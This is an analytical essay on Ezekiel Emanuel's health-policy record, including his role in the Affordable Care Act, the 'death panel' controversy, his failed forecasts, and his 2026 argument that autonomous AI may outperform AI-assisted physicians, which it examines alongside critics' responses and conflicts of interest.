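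Emanuel and Fuchs accepted that a single-payer system, in which one public insurer covers everyone, would be cheaper to run. They estimated that administration would take 3 to 4 percent of spending under single payer, about 10 percent under vouchers, and more than 15 percent under an individual mandate, a law requiring people to buy insurance. But they argued that the saving would come only once, and that costs would then keep rising from the lower level. Most American single-payer proposals kept fee-for-service payment, in which doctors earn more by providing more services. A plan paid a fixed sum per member makes more money if it keeps people well and avoids useless treatment.

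In Carnegie Council's *A Conversation with Ezekiel Emanuel on Health Care Reform* (2014), Emanuel added that Medicare was already slow to change with about 50 million members, and that a single-payer programme six times as large would risk gridlock. He also thought Congress would never pass single payer. The American Prospect's *Emanuel's Objections* lists similar arguments from his blog posts, including that Canadians trust government more than Americans do, and calls his critique "woefully unconvincing".

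In *Single Payer Meets Managed Competition*, DeGrazia (2008) proposed combining public insurance with private providers who compete for patients. This answers the argument about costs well, because a public insurer can also pay a medical group a fixed sum per patient. A reader commenting on Health Beat's *Ezekiel Emanuel Appointed as Healthcare Advisor* objected that private plans are expensive to run and that a VAT takes too little from the rich. The political argument also counts against Emanuel's own plan, which required a new national tax and would have ended the insurance that most working people had.

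### In the White House

When Barack Obama chose Peter Orszag to run the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, Emanuel emailed him to ask, half joking, whether he needed a doctor on his team. Orszag hired Emanuel as special adviser on health policy. Emanuel's brother Rahm was the president's chief of staff. *Zeke's Anatomy*, a 2009 profile in The New Republic, reported that Emanuel was one of ten officials who met almost daily to work out the administration's health reforms.

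Accounts by Emanuel and people around him connect him with several parts of the Affordable Care Act (ACA):

- **Insurance exchanges.** An unnamed administration official told The New Republic that he was "a key thinker on the exchange" and on how it would fit with new rules for insurers.
- **The Independent Payment Advisory Board.** If Medicare's costs rose too fast, this board's proposals would take effect unless Congress acted to stop them. Emanuel called it "our idea" and said they had copied the commission that closes military bases. The abstract of Columbia Center for Oral History's *Oral history interview with Ezekiel J. Emanuel, 2021* (2021) records that he and Orszag pushed for it. Congress repealed the board in 2018, before it had any members.
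- **Penalties for hospitals.** About one Medicare patient in five was back in hospital within 30 days. The law cut payments to hospitals that did badly on this measure, starting at 1 percent. Emanuel had thought 10 percent necessary, but in 2014 he said that the smaller penalty had worked, though partly through "gimmickry".
- **Preventive care.** HealthLeaders Media's *A hard-charging doctor on Obama's team* (2009) reported that he pressed for much lower copayments for it.
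- **Talks with Republicans.** Orszag brought back the demands of Olympia Snowe, a Republican senator from Maine, and asked Emanuel to make sure the bill met them. She voted for it in committee and against it on the Senate floor.

The Hastings Center calls him "instrumental in drafting" the law. That is fair if it means he helped design some of its provisions, but the best evidence for his role in the payment board and the penalties is his own later account. He did not write the whole law. In the Miller Center's *Peter Orszag Oral History, interview 1*, Orszag recalled that the administration let Congress write the bill to avoid repeating the failure of Bill Clinton's reform, and that it waited too long to step in.

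The law also differed greatly from the plan in his book.

| Feature | *Healthcare, Guaranteed* | Affordable Care Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets insurance | Everyone, automatically | Most people; forecasters expected about 94 percent |
| Employer insurance | Loses its tax exemption and fades away | Stays; large firms that do not offer it pay penalties |
| Medicaid | No new members | Expands to more people on low incomes |
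| Medicare | No new members | Stays, with changes in how it pays |
| Exchanges | For nearly everyone | Mainly for people without employer or public insurance |
| Past illness | Insurers must accept everyone | The same |
| Help with premiums | The voucher covers the standard plan in full | Subsidies that depend on income |
| Source of money | One dedicated VAT | Various taxes and savings in Medicare |
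| Control of costs | A fixed budget and fixed payments per member | Trials of new payment methods, penalties and the payment board |
| Medical injuries | Regional centres compensate patients | Small steps towards malpractice reform |

His plan and the law mainly share the exchanges and the rule on past illness. In the book he had criticised mandate plans of this type, dismissing any cost and quality measures in them as "lipstick" initiatives. The official who spoke to The New Republic said that in government he worked on the president's plan rather than his own. In 2014 his main regret was that the law did too little about costs, above all that it set no timetable for moving most payments away from fee-for-service.

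Emanuel also lost an argument over how to run the insurance exchanges. According to a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald, he and Obama's economic advisers lobbied in spring 2010 for an outside "czar" with business experience to oversee the Affordable Care Act. Obama did not appoint one, and the federal exchange barely worked for its first two months in 2013. Emanuel was still calling for a chief executive in 2014.

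### The "death panel" episode

On 24 July 2009 the *New York Post* published "Deadly Doctors", by Betsy McCaughey, a former lieutenant governor of New York. According to Time, she accused Emanuel in the column of wanting to limit care for "a grandmother with Parkinson's or a child with cerebral palsy". Three days later Michele Bachmann, a Minnesota Republican, repeated the charges in the House of Representatives. On 7 August Sarah Palin, the 2008 Republican vice-presidential candidate, cited Bachmann's speech and called Emanuel's approach "Orwellian". She wrote that her parents, or her baby with Down's syndrome, would have to stand in front of "Obama's 'death panel'".

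No bill contained such a panel. Palin later linked the charge to a clause under which Medicare would have paid doctors for voluntary conversations with patients about end-of-life care. The final law omitted the clause. Emanuel, who had long opposed legalising euthanasia, called the charge "an outright lie, a complete fabrication" and said that some of his attackers had themselves supported living wills.

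Fact-checkers agreed with Emanuel about the bill. D'Angelo Gore of FactCheck.org found that its provisions for comparing treatments explicitly gave officials no power to dictate what insurers covered. McCaughey had largely quoted Emanuel out of context, according to the New York Times report *Bioethicist Becomes a Lightning Rod for Criticism* (2009). Her sources included the paper on the complete lives system, which dealt only with scarce treatments, and a 2008 article in which he criticised doctors for overusing treatments of little proven value.

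A third source, harder to explain away, was his 1996 *Hastings Center Report* article "Where Civic Republicanism and Deliberative Democracy Meet". He argued that liberals and communitarians were coming to share an ideal of citizens who reason well and take part in public debate. A society that adopted this ideal would guarantee health services that help people become and remain active citizens, but not services for people who can never take part. His examples were "not guaranteeing health services to patients with dementia" and guaranteeing help for children with learning disabilities so that they could learn to read and reason.

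FactCheck.org was only partly right to say that he was describing a philosophical trend. Emanuel wrote that he was not fully defending the ideal, and did not propose a law. But he saw an agreement that he welcomed as a principled way to separate basic services from optional ones, and the ideal is close to the liberal communitarianism of his own 1991 book. A reader could fairly conclude that he found the ideal attractive and was prepared to consider what it meant for people with dementia.

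McCaughey's claim that he wanted to reserve care for "the nondisabled" is still false. Most disabled people can take part in public life, and the article discussed what care a society should guarantee, not what it should forbid. But the test would exclude some people with severe intellectual disabilities, and a patient without money may get no care if nobody guarantees it. The voucher plan is the best evidence that Emanuel did not carry this idea into his policy work, because it gives everyone the same standard benefits whatever their age or health.

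### Mothers and children, or HIV?

Emanuel had a more direct effect on foreign aid. The largest American programme in global health was PEPFAR, which George W. Bush started in 2003 to fight HIV. Emanuel argued that simple treatments for illnesses such as pneumonia and diarrhoea could save more lives, especially young ones, at lower cost. He wanted maternal and child health to take priority over further growth in HIV funding. The New Republic reported that one of his memos led to a small shift of new money in that direction, to the dismay of HIV activists.

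The HIV researcher Anand Reddi replied that moving money away from HIV would endanger treatment for millions of people and undo progress against the epidemic. Emanuel's proposal concerned future increases, so it did not require anyone to stop treatment. But HIV patients need drugs for life, and a clinic whose budget stops growing may have to turn new patients away. Emanuel's case is strong if the only aim is to save the most lives per dollar, but weaker if donors also have a duty to the people who depend on the treatment programmes they have built up.

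### Later books and their forecasts

After leaving the White House in January 2011, Emanuel wrote three more books on health systems. *Reinventing American Health Care* (2014) covers the history of American health care, explains the ACA and predicts what would follow. *Prescription for the Future* (2017) draws twelve practices from medical groups that, in his judgment, gave better care for less money. *Which Country Has the World's Best Health Care?* (2020) compares eleven countries and finds no overall winner.

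In the 2014 book he predicted that by 2025 "few private-sector employers will still be providing health insurance", as quoted in The Hill's *Former O-Care adviser*. He expected under 20 percent of private-sector workers to have such insurance, according to PNHP's *Ezekiel Emanuel*, a page by doctors who campaign for single payer. He was badly wrong, as employers still cover more than 70 percent of workers, according to the study *Healthcare Inc*. The exchanges did grow, from 8 million people in 2014 to 24.3 million in 2025, a figure that Holtz-Eakin (2025), a critic of the law, gave in testimony to the Senate. But they did not replace employer insurance, and 22.4 million of those enrolled in 2025 qualified for subsidies.

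He also expected every state to expand Medicaid by 2020. Twelve had not done so by the end of that year, and ten still had not in 2025. A third prediction was that insurance companies would disappear because hospitals would take over their work. "I was wrong," he wrote in BenefitsPRO's *Will These 9 Megatrends Define Health Care for the Next Ten Years* (2023). Insurers had instead moved into providing care.

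His forecast that rapid growth in health costs would end was more accurate. Annual spending rose from about $3 trillion when the book came out to $5.3 trillion, but the economy also grew, and health care's share of it rose only from about 17 to 18 percent.

### The diagnosis of 2026

On 22 September 2026 Emanuel told journalists at the National Press Foundation that American health care was "perpetually broken and getting more broken". The foundation's *Dr. Ezekiel Emanuel on Fixing American Healthcare* lists the five goals he judged it by: universal coverage, sustainable costs, high and improving quality, smaller disparities, and satisfied patients and staff. He said the country met none of them and had "no path to getting there".

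Emanuel thought the American health system was built for emergencies. American patients do well in the first 30 days after a heart attack, but their one-year survival rate is the second lowest among six countries. More than half of Americans have at least two chronic illnesses, and doctors manage common ones such as diabetes and high blood pressure poorly. Primary care, which should do most of the work of managing these illnesses, gets 4 to 5 percent of health spending, compared with 15 to 17 percent in the Netherlands and Norway. He wanted to raise the American share to about 8 percent and have teams provide primary care around the clock.

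He also blamed the insurance market, with its more than 300,000 private plans, although the insurer UnitedHealth Group had sponsored the programme at which he spoke. He said administration costs more than $1 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of all health spending. In 2007 he and Fuchs had predicted that administration would take about that share under a mandate and far less under single payer. He has never accepted that this difference is enough to justify single payer, but it makes his objections harder to defend.

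He expected no serious reform until the Medicare trust fund runs out in 2033, when Congress will have to find more money or cut benefits. He was more hopeful about artificial intelligence, which he thought could improve the care of chronic illness and lower its cost much sooner.

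## How have his views on artificial intelligence in medicine changed?

In 2016 Emanuel expected computers to take over much of the work of radiologists and pathologists. In 2019 he doubted that artificial intelligence (AI) would change medicine much by itself. By 2026 he was arguing that AI would soon do several of a doctor's basic tasks better on its own than with a doctor's help.

### The forecasts of 2016

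Obermeyer and Emanuel (2016), in *Predicting the Future*, wrote about machine learning, in which a program finds rules in data instead of following rules that experts have written for it. They expected it to disrupt three areas of medicine:

1. Prognosis. Algorithms would use thousands of facts from a patient's records and come into use within five years. In their own early work on metastatic cancer, they could pick out large groups of patients with death rates close to 100 percent and others with rates as low as 10 percent.
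2. Medical images. Machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists" within years rather than decades, because these doctors mostly interpret digital images. An algorithm could already replace the second of two radiologists reading a mammogram.
3. Diagnosis. Progress would take about a decade. Doctors lack a firm test for many conditions, much of a medical record is free text, and someone would have to build a separate model for each disease.

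They also warned that an algorithm can mistake chance patterns for real ones, and that a fact that predicts death need not cause it.

The forecast for diagnosis has held up better than the one for images. Large language models (LLMs), programs such as ChatGPT that are trained on huge amounts of text, can read free text and don't need a separate model for each disease. Radiologists have kept their jobs. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) calls better reading of medical images AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, and says randomised trials support it. But Emanuel's own 2026 article treats radiology as an exception, where AI and doctors still work best together because AI alone has not reliably outperformed doctors.

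### The doubts of 2019

In their 2019 *JAMA* article, Emanuel and Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, asked whether AI's value would match the hype. They argued that improving health care depended on getting people to act on data, which was harder than analysing it. The Lown Institute's *Why AI?* reports that they feared a "narrow focus on data and analytics" would distract health systems from "meaningful behavior change".

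The institute illustrated the point with episiotomy, a surgical cut during childbirth that some hospitals still perform at high rates against the advice of specialist groups. If years of research and education had not changed those doctors' practice, a computer's recommendation probably would not either. Patients also ignore information. People who keep smoking despite the well-known risk of lung cancer are unlikely to quit because an algorithm identifies a smaller risk.

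Emanuel still thought in 2026 that doctors were slow to follow good advice. To address this, he and Wachter had wanted to combine data with behavioural economics to change what doctors and patients do. In the new article, he instead proposed doing some tasks without a doctor.

### The case for AI alone

Wachter also contributed to this change by sending Emanuel the manuscript of his book on AI in health care late in 2025, which prompted Emanuel to read the research. Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at Penn, then reviewed the articles published since January 2024 that compared physicians with AI. They chose that date to capture recent models, as they explained in a reply to Wachter, which he published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026).

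The resulting article, "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?", appeared in *JAMA* in August 2026. Emanuel and Baker-Butler wrote it with Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, and his son Neal, who runs an AI health company. They compared autonomous AI, which does a clinical task without a clinician approving each decision, to physicians working alone and to hybrid care, in which a physician uses AI advice and can overrule it.

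They argued that LLMs already rival or outperform physicians at five cognitive tasks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) describe the main studies they relied on.

| Task | Test | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 159 simulated consultations with Google's AMIE system; favourable ratings for drawing out the complaint | 97% | 50% |
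| Diagnosis | 377 complex cases, with OpenAI's o3; correct diagnosis ranked first | 60% | 15.9%, on 302 of the cases |
| Choosing tests | 56 difficult cases on a budget of $8,000, with Microsoft's diagnostic system | Right about four times as often, at 19.1% lower cost | Worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet |
| Prescribing | The 159 AMIE consultations; appropriate treatment | 90% | 37% |
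| Managing chronic illness | Randomised trial of a voice-based AI that adjusted insulin doses; median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

Some of these comparisons put physicians at a disadvantage, because doctors at work can look things up and ask a colleague. The 15.9 percent figure also came from only 20 internists.

Emanuel and his co-authors dismissed a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies had used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they cited a study of GPT-4, also an old model, in which the model alone had a median score of 92 percent for diagnostic reasoning and physicians using it scored 76 percent. They had some reason to treat the two differently, since a newer model will probably beat doctors if an old one does, while an old model's failure is weak evidence about its successors. But this reasoning also makes their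 thesis hard to refute, because most models are out of date by the time a study of them appears.

The authors forecast that autonomous AI would be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. Emanuel and Baker-Butler repeated the forecast in a September STAT essay, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026). The forecast does not cover surgery, childbirth or other work that robots cannot yet do alone. The authors also acknowledged a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, for example at diagnosing an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes.

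### How a correction can do harm

The *JAMA* article cites a 2024 meta-analysis as evidence that a doctor who checks an AI system's work can make the results worse. The meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but made them worse when the AI was better.

Emanuel explained why in an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive, a trade publication. Doctors who correct an AI system also introduce errors, and the better the system is, the more likely a given correction is to be a mistake. As an invented example, suppose a physician corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 3 percent of its correct answers.

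| Per 1,000 cases | AI errs in 10% | AI errs in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the physician corrects | 50 | 5 |
| Correct answers the physician wrongly overrules | 27 | About 30 |
| Errors in hybrid care | 77 (7.7%) | About 35 (3.5%) |

The physician removes 23 errors per 1,000 cases from the weaker system's work but adds about 25 to the better system's. At these rates, she adds more errors than she removes when the AI errs in fewer than about 5.7 percent of cases.

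The example assumes that physicians would wrongly overrule the AI no less often even as it improved. If they came to trust a system that errs in 1 percent of cases, and wrongly overruled fewer than about one in 200 of its correct answers, their checks would still help. The *JAMA* article gives two reasons to doubt that this would happen. About 75 percent of studies of algorithmic advice have found that people distrust and override it, even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and experts do this most. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skill they need to catch its errors, as researchers have observed in endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

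The calculation also treats all errors as equal. If the five errors a doctor corrects would have been fatal and the 30 she introduces are trivial, patients are better off with her involved.

### Can AI get the facts from a patient?

Wachter, Emanuel's co-author in 2019, became one of his main critics in 2026. Wachter agreed that AI often outperforms doctors when it has "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may hinder it if they intervene. But he argued that patients usually don't know which details matter, so a physician has to draw out those details.

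His evidence was an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which members of the public used LLMs to work through medical scenarios. The models identified a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when given the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so less than 35 percent of the time.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that these people were not patients but were passing on someone else's case. One described the worst headache of a person's life as a "bad headache", which a real sufferer would not have done. Emanuel and Baker-Butler preferred the AMIE study, in which expert physicians also rated the AI above doctors for taking a family history (50 percent of ratings were favourable, against 21 percent for doctors) and a medication history (68 percent against 45).

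The criticism of the Oxford study is reasonable, but it applies to the AMIE study too, because AMIE's patients were actors who were also describing an illness they did not have.

Emanuel's better evidence comes from a 2025 study by Zeltzer and colleagues in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which examined 461 real visits to a virtual urgent care service. Each patient first had a structured online chat with an AI system, which then recommended treatment. A physician with access to those recommendations then saw the patient and made the final decision. Physicians who later reviewed the visits rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77 percent of cases and the treating physicians' decisions in 67 percent. Emanuel and Baker-Butler took this as proof that AI's advantage does not depend on curated facts.

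The study has serious limits, and Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out several of them. The complaints were simple, mainly respiratory and urinary. In 21 percent of cases the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything, so an autonomous service would have needed somewhere to send those patients. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. Zeltzer and colleagues also did not know whether the treating physicians had looked at the AI's advice, and a doctor who never read it did not overrule it. The study is good evidence that AI can collect enough information from real patients with simple problems, but much weaker evidence that hybrid care is worse than AI alone.

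### Better answers and better health

The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the studies did not examine real-world medicine, so the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven". Emanuel agreed that few of the studies had taken place in real clinics. In his view, the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment keeps researchers from running such studies.

One recent study partly addresses Topol's point. Harvard Medical School's *LLM outperformed physicians on clinical tasks* describes a comparison that included real emergency-room data, for which the AI worked from messy patient charts. Two attending physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing which were the AI's, and the results favoured the AI, according to Fortune (2026). However, the AI only read records and did not treat patients.

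John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), also complained that some of the studies were only simulations and some contradicted the authors' conclusion. Emanuel replied that the forecast was about medicine four years later, when AI would be far more advanced, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Wired* story. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but a simulation cannot show that patients recover sooner, even with a much better model.

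In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji cited a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics as an example of good decisions not leading to good health. An LLM advised clinicians as they worked. Their documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans improved, but treatment failed about as often as without the AI. Ranji compared this with decades of efforts to improve hospitals, in which better scores on measurable steps often did not lead to better care.

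Emanuel could respond that the trial tested hybrid care, because the Kenyan clinicians remained in charge. But his own 2019 argument explains the result at least as well, since a better plan does not help a patient who cannot or will not follow it, whoever wrote it.

A trial that assigned real patients to AI alone, a physician alone or the two together would address most of these objections. It would also meet the requirement that experts genuinely disagree about which treatment is better, one of several requirements for research that Emanuel, Wendler and Grady set out in 2000.

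### What else do doctors do?

In his other objection, Wachter compared physicians to a hotel doorman who is replaced by an automatic door. The door works, but the hotel discovers that the doorman also did other things, such as greeting guests and calling taxis. Physicians likewise do more than diagnose and choose treatments, and Wachter expected patients to keep valuing that other work.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that keeping a doorman does not kill anyone, whereas relying on physicians can. They wrote that physicians misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and that between 15 and 35 percent of older people living outside institutions receive drugs that are inappropriate for them under guidelines. They compared hybrid care to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they said still kill 70 percent more people than self-driving Waymo cars would.

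These figures show that doctors often make mistakes, but not how many of those mistakes an autonomous system would avoid or what patients would lose in exchange. Emanuel was less certain about the error rate when he told Chief Healthcare Executive that nobody has "a good handle" on how often doctors misdiagnose patients, and that researchers need that figure before they can compare doctors with AI.

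The AMA rejects the idea of medicine without physicians in control. The framework it released in August 2026 lists human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology among a physician's lasting duties. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that Whyte doubted people with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Whyte later conceded that Emanuel might be right about the tasks, but said that medicine is "not a collection of tasks".

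Emanuel answers the AMA with his argument about overruling. If physician control makes care less accurate, its defenders have to explain how else it benefits patients. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, offered an answer in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that someone has to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept a risk on her behalf and answer for the result, and that AI cannot do this however accurate it becomes.

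Emanuel's early work supports part of that answer. The woman with breast cancer in his 1992 paper faced a choice about chemotherapy that the medical evidence did not settle, and he thought a good doctor would help her examine her values. The *JAMA* article measures prescribing by whether the treatment follows guidelines, but guidelines would not have settled her choice. An AI system might also hold that kind of conversation, but it is not among the article's five tasks.

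### Who stands to gain?

Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides primary care with AI. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI, whose models the article praises. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla acknowledged investing in a primary-care company that his son co-founded, where doctors supervise AI assistants. Such a company could save a great deal of money if the law let the assistants work unsupervised.

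Emanuel has a financial tie of his own as a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in health care, according to *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece in The Medical Republic. It also criticised *JAMA* for describing the article, also an opinion piece, as a "peer-reviewed study" in a press release.

In 2017 Emanuel and his Penn colleague Matthew McCoy had argued, also in *JAMA*, that people should stop calling conflicts of interest "potential". A conflict exists as soon as a secondary interest, such as money, could distort someone's judgment, whether or not it does. By that standard the Khoslas had a conflict when they wrote about autonomous AI, even if it didn't bias them. The conflict gives readers a reason to check which studies the authors left out, and why, though it doesn't make the studies they cited wrong.

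### What has to come first

Emanuel does not think hospitals can simply switch autonomous AI on. He named four matters that need settling:

1. Regulation. Someone has to decide when a system is good enough to treat people. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration issued a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI devices much as the profession assesses physicians. Utah already lets an AI system prescribe some medicines without a physician in the loop.
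2. Liability. Autonomous systems will make mistakes, and the law assumes that a human is supervising. Emanuel expects the public to forgive a death caused by a machine less readily than one caused by a doctor.
3. Payment. Insurers have no category for care that involves no clinician.
4. Medical training. He wants schools to accept that AI will be better than any student at some tasks, and to spend more time on empathy and on patients' psychological and social needs.

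Physicians are already trying to settle the question of liability in their favour. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *Docs' AI angst* that in November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. The AMA also wants hospitals, insurers and technology vendors to take responsibility when they require doctors to use a product that causes harm. The proposal is reasonable for a doctor who had no choice about the tool, but it is hard to reconcile with the AMA's insistence that physicians keep control, since accountability is one of the main reasons for giving them control.

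Emanuel says hospitals will still need skilled doctors who can work without AI when a power failure or cyberattack shuts down the computers. Those doctors would need regular practice at diagnosis and prescribing, the tasks he expects AI to take over. If they practise on real patients, then by his own argument some of those patients will get worse care.
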